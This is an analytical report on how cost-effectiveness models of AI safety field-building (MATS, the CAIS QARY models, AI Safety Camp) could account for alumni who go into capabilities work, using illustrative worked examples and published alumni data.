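# Representing possible harm in cost-effectiveness models of AI safety field-building

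## What field-building models measure and where harm enters

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Field-building is the effort to expand that work by recruiting and training people and setting up organizations. In a 2026 review of field-building careers, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. It credits much of the growth to deliberate recruitment.

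A funder who wants more AI safety work can pay for talent programs or direct research grants. A talent program is a fellowship, course, student group or similar scheme meant to bring people into AI safety careers. One example is MATS, which supports 100 fellows twice a year and is the largest AI safety fellowship according to Ryan Kidd, who wrote its 2026 fundraising appeal. For winter 2027, MATS offers twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, a mentor from an AI company or research group, a $6,400 monthly stipend, housing, meals, travel, and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical fellows. A direct research grant pays existing researchers for specified AI safety work. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, gives researchers up to £1 million and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round.

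The talent program and direct grants draw on the same budgets, so funders have to compare them. The argument for the talent program is that a few organizers can start many careers, each of which may last for years. Grants buy immediate work that the funder can specify in advance, from people with a track record. The sums are large. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team reports that it gave away over $150 million in 2025, and the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest built partly on best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants of all kinds at about $400 million for that year.

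Where trainees end up also matters. Two field-building organizations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 AI safety research fellows will go through training in 2026, 80,000 Hours reports. The whole field had roughly 1,000 full-time people a year earlier, and some safety jobs already draw hundreds of applicants. Unless the field grows very fast, many fellows will take their skills elsewhere, and AI companies hire people with those skills.

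### What a model counts

A cost-effectiveness model estimates how much good a sum of money does. For field-building, that good is usually measured in units of research labor, such as the quality-adjusted research year. This report uses a simpler unit, the safety-year, which is the value of one year's work by a median AI safety researcher.

Any field-building model needs a counterfactual, a guess at what would have happened without the money. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. As a cautious case, 80,000 Hours assumes the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join, which credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. That total is proportional to the assumed 10%.

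The model also has to account for uncertainty about what each participant will do. It calculates an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products.

A physics graduate with a job offer from a bank joins an AI safety fellowship. Afterwards, she may become a safety researcher, take the bank job, or use her new experience and contacts to get a job in capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful, at an AI company. Suppose the probabilities are 32% for safety, 64% for the bank and 4% for capabilities, and that a change of career amounts to five years of work. A model that counts only safety work assigns 5 safety-years to the safety career and 0 to the other two, so the expected value for this fellow is 0.32 × 5, or 1.6 safety-years.

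If the odds were instead 32% for safety, 0% for the bank and 68% for capabilities, the answer would still be 1.6. A program that sent two-thirds of its fellows to speed up AI would therefore score the same as one where those fellows went back to their old plans.

People disagree about whether capabilities work is harmful. The usual argument that it is harmful is that faster progress in AI leaves less time to learn how to make systems safe. But *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to weighing how research bears on catastrophic risk, describes the overall effects of greater capabilities on safety as mixed. Someone who thinks these effects cancel out can keep the value of capabilities work at zero, but anyone else needs a different number. Leaving out the effects of capabilities work can also hide benefits. If the physics graduate had been on her way to the AI company, moving into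 safety would have removed five years of capabilities work and added five years of safety work, but the model would have counted only the added safety work.

The harm discussed so far has a known direction and is simply not counted. Sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action does good or harm on balance, is a worse problem. Some critics think AI safety as a whole has done mostly harm so far. 80,000 Hours gives two of their reasons, that the field sped up AI by advertising its economic potential and that it slowed political coordination by tying the subject to liberal politics. If the critics are right, the safety careers may also do more harm than good, and no adjustment to the 4% will correct the estimate.

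80,000 Hours has seen field-building backfire when people take up harmful work, do promising work badly, or alienate potential allies. It judges these outcomes significantly rarer than the good ones, but it does field-building itself, and its judgment rests more on experience than on any count. The judgment also covers only how often harm occurs, not how large it is. Improbable but very harmful outcomes, the negative tail of the distribution of impact, can outweigh everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fellow in a thousand goes on to do damage equal to 2,000 safety-years. The expected loss is then 2 safety-years per fellow, more than the 1.6 gained. Alumni records probably wouldn't reveal this risk. MATS had 446 alumni when Kidd wrote his appeal, and a group of that size would contain no such person about 64% of the time.

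A modeler can represent harm in three ways. The first is to put a negative weight on harmful careers. The model subtracts a harm weight, w, for each year of a median capabilities researcher's work, where w is the number of safety-years that one such year cancels. The second is to replace the single estimate of the program's impact with a probability distribution over its sign and size, so that a small chance of enormous harm affects the result. The third is to keep the estimates unchanged but have the funder choose using a downside-averse rule, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would.

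### A million dollars, spent two ways

This matters to a funder only if it changes what they should fund, which a worked example can test. The example's inputs are illustrative. A few are close to real figures, but nobody has measured the full set.

One million dollars funds 25 fellows at $40,000 each, close to the $40,800 that Kidd gives as the actual cost of one more MATS fellow. Of the 25, 8 take a counterfactual safety career, meaning one they would not have had without the program. One takes a counterfactual capabilities career, and the other 16 do not change course. The ratio of 8 to 1 comes from what MATS reports about its alumni, though it describes jobs held and not careers changed. Each new career counts for 5 discounted years. Discounting makes later years count for less than earlier ones, so a much longer career can be equivalent to five years of work today.

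The same million spent on grants buys 10 researcher-years. The recipients are experienced, so each of their years is worth 2 safety-years. Their research also has a small, unintended spillover to capabilities, which the example sets at 0.5 capabilities-years in total.

| | Talent program | Direct research grants |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1 million | $1 million |
| What it buys | 25 fellows at $40,000 | 10 researcher-years |
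| Counterfactual safety careers | 8 (32%) | none |
| Counterfactual capabilities careers | 1 (4%) | none |
| No change of course | 16 (64%) | not applicable |
| Value of each unit | 5 discounted years per career | 2 safety-years per researcher-year |
| Safety-years | 40 | 20 |
| Capabilities-years | 5 | 0.5 |

With no harm counted, the program wins 40 to 20. A safety-year costs $25,000 through the program and $50,000 through the grants.

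That lead depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. According to Kidd, 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. If the fellows in the example did equally well, 20 of the 25 would end up in the field, and the 8 counterfactual careers would mean that the program made the difference for 40% of those 20. At 20%, the program would add 4 careers and 20 safety-years, tying with the grants before any harm is counted. At the 10% that 80,000 Hours supposes for BlueDot, it would add 2 careers and 10 safety-years, half as many as the grants. That 10% is probably too low for a twelve-week paid fellowship, which presumably changes more minds than a course does. Still, a funder who doubts that the program made the difference for 8 of the 25 fellows (32%) could prefer the grants without a theory of harm.

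The example also favors the grants because it leaves out the value of research that fellows do during the twelve-week program, although MATS alumni had produced more than 120 papers in three and a half years.

### Why the grants carry a spillover

Counting capabilities-years against safety research reflects a standard worry in the field that such research can also make AI systems more capable in general. These side effects are usually called capabilities externalities, and *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page in the AI Safety Book textbook, tells researchers to watch for them.

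Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers hoped it would make models do what people want, but it also made them more capable. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, cites it as the standard example of safety work that accidentally improved general capabilities. Other lines of work could have similar effects. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that interpretability research, which looks for ways to understand what happens inside a model, can help developers build the next models faster because they understand their current ones better. The same essay points out that an AI system that reliably obeys its user can help that user write code for a more dangerous system.

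Harm can also arise more slowly, through the market. In the UK government's February 2026 press release on the Alignment Project, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan names trust as one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and presents alignment research as a way to remove that barrier. A funder of direct research grants is thus presenting wider use of AI as one of the benefits of the research. Wider use brings AI companies revenue that they can spend on capabilities work, even though it does not itself make systems more powerful.

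There is some statistical evidence that safety and capabilities are hard to separate. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. From these they computed one capabilities score per model, using the dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared each model's rank on that score with its rank on tests used to measure safety. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The general-ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so on this evidence the two alignment tests behaved much like additional tests of ability.

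Among the finished models compared, the more capable ones tend to score higher on some safety tests. A grantmaker who judges projects by their gains on such tests may therefore be paying for capabilities without knowing it. But the result does not show that a year of safety research makes any model more capable, which is what the 0.5 in the example stands for.

The spillover also varies by project. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* gives the example of anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs unlike those a model has seen before. Scores on that task tend to rise with a model's general accuracy, but researchers can improve them without improving accuracy, and the paper asks them to show this by also measuring a method's effect on general performance. The spillover may be much larger for projects that try to make AI systems better at conceptual reasoning so that they can help with safety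 research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that weak conceptual reasoning also holds back ordinary AI development, so success would speed up both. A portfolio of such grants could produce far more than 0.5 capabilities-years, though a careful funder could probably get below that figure by choosing other projects.

The program's graduates go on to do safety research, so its 40 safety-years should also have a spillover. At the grants' rate of 0.05 capabilities-years per researcher-year, this would add 2 capabilities-years, which the example leaves out. The example also leaves out any fellows whom the program draws away from capabilities work, each of whom would subtract 5 capabilities-years from the total. With the current inputs, the program produces one capabilities-year for every 8 safety-years, and the grants produce one for every 40.

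## Published models of field-building programs

In July 2023, modelers working for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does AI safety research and field-building, published cost-effectiveness estimates for seven programs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four programs for students, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers three for people who already work in machine learning. The results are out of date, because CAIS had already discontinued one of the programs by the time of publication and the inputs describe a much smaller field than today's. The formula is less dated, and it shows how a model of this kind treats a participant who takes up harmful work.

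### The quality-adjusted research year

Both analyses measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist at peak productivity and of average ability for the machine learning community. The work must be on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs meant to fool them.

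The models convert all other work into this unit with exchange rates. The rate for job type, called scientist-equivalence, is 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. CAIS sets the rate for topic, called relevance, 10 times as high for research on trojans (hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model) as for research on adversarial robustness, and 100 times as high for research on making AI systems averse to power. Topics with limited relevance to safety count for 0.

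The expected QARYs for one participant are:

scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral covers the 60 years after the program starts. The model calculates it for each participant with and without the program, then sums the differences to get the program's benefit. Dividing that benefit by the program's cost in millions of dollars gives its cost-effectiveness.

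The modelers illustrate the formula with a toy program that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would work from year 2 to year 60. The program would lead those who become researchers to study adversarial robustness (relevance 1) instead of something of little use to safety (relevance 0). Each student is therefore worth 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs, and all ten are worth 11.6, or 58 QARYs per million dollars. The toy program changes only what the students would work on, not their chance of becoming researchers. The full models allow for both effects.

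A QARY differs from a safety-year. A safety researcher of average ability produces about 10 QARYs a year on a topic with relevance 10, and about 100 on a topic with relevance 100.

### One program, step by step

One of the four student programs pays stipends to undergraduates who research machine learning safety. Its budget is $50,000, of which $1,900 is fixed cost. If each student is worth 1.16 QARYs, as in the toy program, the benefit is 28 QARYs, which implies about 24 students at $2,000 each.

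The modelers then replace the flat 2% with a series of hurdles. A student has to pursue safety research seriously, perhaps through an internship, then get into a top PhD program or go without one, and then find a job at a strong research institution. Weighting the possible jobs by scientist-equivalence raises the total from 28 to 130 QARYs.

Adding ability and relevance raises it again, to 900. The students' average ability is about 1, so nearly all of this increase comes from the topics they are expected to choose.

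The last step adjusts for lower productivity early in a career, for people who leave AI, and for when the research is done. It cuts the total from 900 to 17. Much of the drop comes from the time discount, under which research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today. At that rate, the toy program's 58-year career is worth about 2.9 years of work done today.

The modelers defend the 20% by noting that research topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first. Someone who joins a field of three people works on more neglected problems and can influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300. The modelers think even 30% is plausible, but acknowledge that others expect the best safety work to need more advanced models than exist yet. Now that over a thousand people work in the field, the argument about early growth is weaker, except for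 new topics. Shorter forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive strengthen the case for a high figure.

The running example gives each new career five discounted years. At a 20% discount rate, that is the most a career of any length can be worth, and only someone who starts immediately and never leaves comes close. The example therefore favors the talent program under CAIS's assumptions. A smaller figure would reduce the program's 40 safety-years and 5 capabilities-years in the same proportion but leave the grants' 20 safety-years unchanged.

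### Results and baselines

CAIS compared its programs with two baselines that roughly correspond to direct research grants. One funds a talented research scientist for one year, and the other funds a PhD student for five years. In both, the person switches from a topic with relevance 0 to trojans research, and the benefit ends when the funding ends.

| Program | Type | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
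|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, high school students) | Student | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS (summer course, undergraduates) | Student | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | Student | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | Student | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (prize) | Professional | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | Professional | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
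| Social at the NeurIPS conference | Professional | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Cheaper workshop | Professional, hypothetical | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Power aversion prize | Professional, hypothetical | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Research scientist, 1 year | Baseline | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| PhD student, 5 years | Baseline | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

All the professional programs are more cost-effective than both baselines. Among the student programs, the stipends beat the scientist baseline, the student group falls between the scientist and PhD student baselines, and MLSS and Atlas fall below both. Whether the student group is more cost-effective than a grant therefore depends on the baseline.

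The social's figure is more plausible than it first looks. The event cost about $15 per guest, which implies roughly 350 guests, and the organizers counted anyone who stayed longer than five minutes. The model attributes about 0.4 QARYs to each guest, as much as an average scientist working on a topic with relevance 100 produces in about eight hours. The estimate still rests on guesses about how a party changes what people work on. The modelers also expect socials to scale much less well than workshops and prizes, so a funder couldn't spend a million dollars at this rate of return.

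The modelers acknowledge that most of their inputs were second-hand guesses, made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. They estimated relevance by asking people who ran such programs what participants worked on before and after, and they say this method is not robust. The organizers of Atlas were too busy to check the inputs for their program, so the modelers leaned toward optimistic values where they were very unsure. Atlas still came last, mostly because of its high cost per student.

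Readers who commented on the student analysis had trouble with its baselines. One doubted that paying a single scientist for a year could produce more than 80 years of research. Another reader worked out the explanation, and the modelers confirmed it. In the model, the scientist has 10 times average ability and works on a topic with relevance 10. Multiplying these gives 100, and small adjustments for time and productivity reduce it to 84.

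The gap between the scientist and the PhD student was harder to accept. The scientist produces 84 QARYs per year of funding and the student about 1.7. The modelers explained that a student's hour counts for a tenth of a scientist's, that students halfway through a PhD are about half as productive as they will be at their peak, and that discounting roughly halves the value of work spread over five years. They defended the tenfold difference between a scientist and a new PhD by noting how few graduates become scientists and how much more often other researchers cite those who do. Citations are a reasonable measure of influence within a field, but they don't measure how much a student would contribute to a specific safety project.

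Another reader found ability set to 1 in every parameter file in the published code and asked where the scientist's factor of 10 came from. That question is the last comment in the thread. The published 84 requires a factor of about 100, so the extra 10 must enter the calculation somewhere. With ability at 1, the scientist would produce about 17 QARYs per million dollars and the PhD student 3.5. MLSS would then narrowly beat the scientist, and even Atlas would beat the PhD student. The talent programs get no comparable bonus, since their participants' average ability ranges from about 0.9 to 1.5. Some of the factor may be justified if a funder can pick people with excellent track records, but 10 is a lot to assume for only one side of the comparison.

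### What happens to harmful careers

Neither analysis uses a negative value for relevance. The lowest value in either is 0.

If the physics graduate from the running example takes the bank job, she leaves the AI profession, so the model stops counting her work. If she joins an AI company to do capabilities work, she stays in the profession and the model keeps counting her work, but each year adds nothing because the natural relevance for her topic is 0. The model therefore gives the program no extra credit for drawing her away from capabilities work.

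The zero comes from the inputs, and the formula would also work with a negative number. Relevance is an exchange rate between an hour on one topic and an hour on another, so someone who thinks capabilities work is harmful can enter a rate below 0.

Suppose the toy program has one scientist doing capabilities work for every eight working on adversarial robustness, as in the running example. A year of the safety work counts as one safety-year, and the capabilities work has a relevance of −w, where w is the harm weight. Average relevance then falls from 1 to (8 − w)/9. The program produces 10.3 QARYs instead of 11.6 when w is 0, 9.0 when w is 1, and none when w is 8. When w is 20, it does 15.5 QARYs of damage.

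This is the smallest possible change to the model, but the negative number would pass through all the other factors, which the modelers chose with safety research in mind. The model counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist, but engineers may matter much more than that to a company training large models. The 20% discount is also hard to apply to harm, because it rests on the value of being early in a neglected field, and capabilities work is not neglected. A better version would calculate harm separately, with its own values for job type, ability and discount, and then subtract it. It would do the same for the careers people would have had without the program, so that the program got credit for moving someone out of capabilities work.

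Very little harm would be enough to change some of the results. The modelers estimate that the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition for teams, raised the average relevance of entrants' research from 5.05 to 5.15 among scientists, professors and PhD students. If one in a thousand of these entrants moved to work with a relevance of −100, as harmful as research on power aversion is useful, the average would fall by slightly more than 0.1, wiping out the gain. There is no evidence that any entrant did this, and the organizers wouldn't notice one in a thousand. But when the estimated average gain is this small, modelers can't safely ignore the possibility.

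The modelers tested robustness by varying labor costs, job prospects, the value of different job types and other inputs. The results were fairly stable on a logarithmic scale, with the student group and the social the main exceptions. But each test only made a positive quantity larger or smaller, so none could turn a benefit into a loss. The modelers also observe that reasonable people could disagree about relevance enough to change a program's estimated impact a thousandfold. In their example, a 10% chance of moving someone from relevance 0 to 100 is worth the same as a 1% chance of moving them from 0 to 1,000. By the same arithmetic, a 1% chance of moving someone from 0 to −1,000 would cancel the benefit of the 10% chance.

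CAIS was aware of the risks. Its NeurIPS workshop gave awards to researchers who added an analysis of existential risk to their papers, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends. The student analysis also explicitly covers only benefits for technical safety research. That is defensible when comparing similar programs, since harm would change their order only if some sent more people into capabilities work than others, but less so when comparing a talent program with grants, because their harmful side effects probably differ in kind and size.

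Users who disagree with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) can change the inputs to its cost-benefit models. *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models* has a tab for the most contentious concepts, and the modelers invited people with different views to publish their own models.

### The cost of a new researcher at AI Safety Camp

A simpler approach is to estimate the cost of producing one researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. Holton and Yagudin did this in January 2024 for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small teams that work on a project with a mentor for a few weeks. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy whose directors are alumni of the camp. The assessment discloses this conflict of interest.

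Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people who had attended three of the camps and found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left 8 (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. They also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 4 of the 24 who replied (17%) called the camp pivotal. If the camps changed nobody else's career, that is 1.6% of all 249 participants. Overall, they estimated that 5–10% of participants changed course because of the camp.

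The organizers proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. Dividing cost by new researchers gives $6,000 to $60,000 each, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. The often-quoted $30,000 combines the largest budget with the highest conversion rate. If the true rate were 1.6%, the cost at the same budget would be nearly $190,000 per new researcher.

The running example's talent program pays $125,000 for each counterfactual safety career, about four times the camp's $30,000. It spends $40,000 per fellow and changes a third of its fellows' careers, while the camp spends at most $3,000 per participant and changes perhaps a twelfth. The two programs may not be producing the same thing, however. In the comments on Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, one person recalled that the 2018 camp accepted about 80% of applicants and MATS in 2023 about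 3%, and argued against comparing them directly. Another objected that the camps had varied too much in format and leadership to count as one program. The reply was that the main estimate uses only three later camps, all virtual, so it may not apply to in-person camps.

One of the assessment's authors also converted the result into QARYs. His first estimate assumed ten QARYs per new researcher and came to 333 per million dollars. A reader pointed out that this ignored CAIS's discount and its low value for engineers, and the corrected figure was about 75. A three-year delay before the research starts would halve that. These figures treat each year of work as worth one QARY, so they would be ten times larger for research on a topic with relevance 10. The camp can therefore come out well below or well above CAIS's scientist baseline, depending on the relevance assumed.

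Holton and Yagudin also point out that someone has to pay the new researchers, a problem that affects the CAIS models too. They estimate that supporting an existing researcher for a year costs about $80,000 and creating a new one costs about $40,000, and they tentatively prefer creating a new one. If a university or a company pays the salary from then on, the funder gets years of research for free. If the same funder has to pay, the new researcher competes with existing projects for money. In the running example, 40 safety-years at $80,000 each would add $3.2 million to the program's $1 million cost. The total comes to $105,000 per safety-year, against $50,000 for the grants, so a funder who expects to pay its own graduates' salaries should choose the grants even if nobody does any harm.

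The assessment is more explicit about harm than the CAIS analyses. Its first assumption is that more AI safety research is good, which it says could be false if the research is ineffective or increases risk. It also assumes that the camp has no negative effects on participants or on the field. Because these assumptions are stated, readers can reject them, but doing so does not change the $30,000 figure, which is a cost per safety researcher and does not account for people who went into capabilities work instead.

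The data could include such people without identifying them. The initial count of 21 includes anyone with new publications on "AI/AIS", so a paper that made models more powerful would have qualified as well as one that made them safer. A closer review, meant to find people who had turned toward safety, reduced the 21 to 8. The organizers' list of jobs alumni later held is less selective. It includes positions at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic alongside those at safety nonprofits, and it does not record what the alumni did in them.

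## Records of where program alumni work

MATS has asked its alumni whether they work on safety or capabilities, which AI Safety Camp's job list doesn't show. In early and mid 2024, it surveyed people from its first four programs, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. MATS reports that 49% of the 72 were working or interning on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) or control (containing systems that don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. 1.4% were working or interning on AI capabilities.

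That 1.4% is one person. MATS first published 7%, or five people, and later corrected it in an erratum. Two of the five had not completed the program before winter 2023–24, so they fell outside the survey's scope. Two of the other three first replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including them would raise the figure to 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because several other alumni from the same programs also replied late.

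The correction is reasonable, but it shows how little data there is. The 72 are not a random sample, since alumni chose whether to reply. Even if they were, one person working in capabilities would be consistent with a true share from almost zero to about 7.5%.

### The 8 to 1 ratio

In a 2026 online discussion about whether such programs lead people into capabilities work, a commenter wrote that, according to longitudinal MATS data, "our alumni" work in safety and capabilities roles at a ratio of 8 to 1. The commenter is probably Kidd, who became MATS's chief executive in 2026, because the comment says "our alumni" and revises an exchange rate between safety and capabilities researchers that Kidd published for MATS in 2023.

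The comment does not give the number of alumni, the date of the data or a definition of either kind of role. In 2024, MATS told a reader that it was separately researching where each alumnus worked and would share the results, and the figure may come from that research. If so, it includes alumni who did not answer the survey and is probably the better estimate, despite the missing details.

By MATS's count, about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, so a ratio of 8 to 1 between that group and alumni in capabilities would put about 10% in capabilities, seven times the share in the survey. That would be about 45 of the 446 alumni, or roughly five per cohort. In 2023, MATS called it "very unlikely" that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers, though cohorts have grown since then.

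The roughly 85 alumni who did not answer the 2024 survey could account for much of the difference. If 8 of them worked on capabilities and 42 on alignment, the ratio for everyone would be 98 to 9, or about 11 to 1. This assumption is plausible because someone who has moved to a product team has less reason to fill in a form about alignment careers. Some alumni may also have changed jobs since the survey.

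A later survey does not settle the question. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the unsigned analysis *MATS fellow selection* (2026), covers 123 alumni who replied in the third quarter of 2025. If all 446 alumni received the survey, about 28% answered. *Where do MATS alumni go?* acknowledges that respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact.

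Its table covers 106 of the respondents. The percentages given put about 101 of them at AI safety organizations and 86 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. That is hard to believe, and the accompanying summary gives a lower range for safety organizations, 50–80% or more depending on the cohort. Even if the table is right, it records employers, not roles, so a person in both groups could be studying a model's risks or training its successor.

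### Over 600 fellows from nine programs

The broadest record covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programs. The largest groups come from MATS (218), GovAI (118) and ERA (84). One researcher compiled the record from individual profiles, using AI tools to extract information and relying on personal judgment to decide who worked in AI safety. This method doesn't depend on survey responses, but the researcher had no formal definition of safety work and described the results as directional.

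The published tables mostly cover how people move between programs. For example, 139 of the 647 fellows (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. When a reader asked how many fellows worked at frontier companies and in what roles, the researcher estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team.

The 4.5% differs from the share of fellows in capabilities work. It would include a lawyer or a policy adviser at a frontier company, but not an engineer building more powerful models at a smaller company or someone on a safety team whose work mainly improves the product. The figure also depends on the mix of programs. GovAI, Talos and IAPS focus on governance and account for about 190 of the fellows, who are less likely than technical fellows to build models. If none of the 30 came from those three programs, the share among the rest would be between 6% and 7%.

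The researcher also found that the share of fellows who had stayed in AI safety was about the same as MATS reports for its own alumni. If that share is 80%, the dataset gives a ratio of about 18 to 1. The 2024 survey gives roughly the same ratio when the two late replies are included.

### How the ratio changes the example

In the running example, the talent program changes the careers of 9 fellows, which adds 45 discounted years of work. The ratio determines how many of those years go to safety. The table assumes that the ratio is the same among fellows who change course as among all alumni. Its last column gives the break-even weight, the harm weight at which the program and the direct research grants are worth the same.

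| Safety to capabilities | Basis | Safety-years | Capabilities-years | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 to 1 | 2024 survey, corrected | 44.2 | 0.8 | 84 |
| 18 to 1 | Nine-program dataset, or 2024 survey with late replies | 42.6 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 8 to 1 | Later MATS figure | 40 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 1 to 1 | Hypothetical | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0.11 |

At 8 to 1, for example, the program is worth 40 − 5w safety-years and the grants are worth 20 − 0.5w, so the two are equal when w is about 4.4.

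Lowering the ratio from 56:1 to 8:1 reduces the program's safety-years by only about a tenth but reduces the break-even weight by a factor of 19. A funder who ignores harm can therefore treat the three records as interchangeable. A funder who thinks a year of capabilities work cancels 10 safety-years should choose the program if they use the dataset, but the grants if they use the later MATS figure.

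The figure of 84 is especially fragile because it depends on the program's 0.8 capabilities-years being only slightly more than the grants' 0.5, and both numbers are little better than guesses.

No record suggests that alumni split evenly between safety and capabilities work. Another participant in the 2026 discussion used an even split as a very pessimistic case and argued that the program would still help. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each group would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. This argument assumes that only the ratio matters. Near those starting numbers, that assumption is equivalent to a harm weight of about 0.1, just low enough for the program to beat the grants. At any weight above 1, a program with an even split does more harm than good.

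### Jobs that fit both categories

These ratios also depend on how alumni classify their own jobs. When a reader of the 2024 survey asked whether safety roles at AI companies counted as alignment work, MATS replied that people in those roles had generally selected alignment or control, and that some had also selected capabilities. So the three alumni who reported capabilities work may include people on safety teams.

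Someone who describes her job as "alignment and pretraining" could reasonably count as a safety researcher, a capabilities researcher, half of each, or both. (Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text.) In a group where only one to three people report capabilities work, the choice of category can change the result severalfold.

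In the example, if the one fellow who goes into capabilities spends half her time on alignment, the program produces 42.5 safety-years and 2.5 capabilities-years, and the break-even weight rises from 4.4 to about 11. If she works only on capabilities but one of the eight safety researchers spends half his time making a product more capable, the break-even weight falls to 2.5.

Job titles won't always resolve this. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that frontier companies separate safety research from production implementation. People in implementation roles put safety ideas into products, and they have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. A survey would probably record their job as safety, even though part of it is keeping the model useful.

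In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work", which extends the worry about spillovers to every safety job. If he is right, sorting alumni into two groups will always lose information. A better model would estimate each job's effects on safety and capabilities separately, as the example already does for the grants.

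### Destinations and effects

Even a perfect record of alumni jobs would not show which jobs people took because of the program. The example credits the program with 40% of the 20 fellows who end up in safety, or eight careers. If eight fellows go into safety for every one who goes into capabilities, another 2.5 would end up in capabilities, and the example's one capabilities career attributes 40% of those to the program too. The two shares could differ, and none of the records measures either one.

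Two things suggest the capabilities share is lower. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway, since the median participant was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. It also kept participants' grants well below what a typical participant could earn in an industry internship, partly to deter people who only wanted a route into AI. If the program caused no capabilities careers, and two of its eight new safety researchers would otherwise have done capabilities work, it would remove 10 capabilities-years and beat the grants at every harm weight.

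However, the same argument makes the 8 safety careers less certain. MATS also reported that its participants generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, so many may already have been heading for safety work.

Programs can also make capabilities careers more likely. In the 2025 survey, alumni most often credited MATS with better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger resume (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Most of these would also help with an application to a capabilities team. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and put the chance that this change was for the better at under 70%. This person would appear in the job records as a success if their research was on alignment.

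Kidd has argued that MATS should get credit mainly for accelerating researchers, not converting them. He thinks that without the program, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Suppose the program changes nobody's direction but gets all 20 safety researchers started a year earlier. With the 20% discount rate from the CAIS models, each earlier start is worth about one year of work, so the program adds 20 safety-years, the same as the grants. The 2.5 fellows who go into capabilities work would also start a year earlier, adding 2.5 capabilities-years compared with 0.5 from the grants, so any positive harm weight would favor the grants.

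In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and asked them, without suggesting answers, to list the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty percent of respondents named a program or organization that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the EA Global and EAGx conferences (12%).

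Respondents named programs without being prompted, so their answers are better evidence than answers to a question about whether a particular program helped. They suggest that field-building affects careers. But Coefficient Giving chose respondents who were already doing the work it wanted or seemed likely to, so the survey can't show how many program participants went elsewhere or what share a program harmed. Coefficient Giving also knew which programs it was funding when it counted the answers, though counting names leaves less room for bias than judging impact would.

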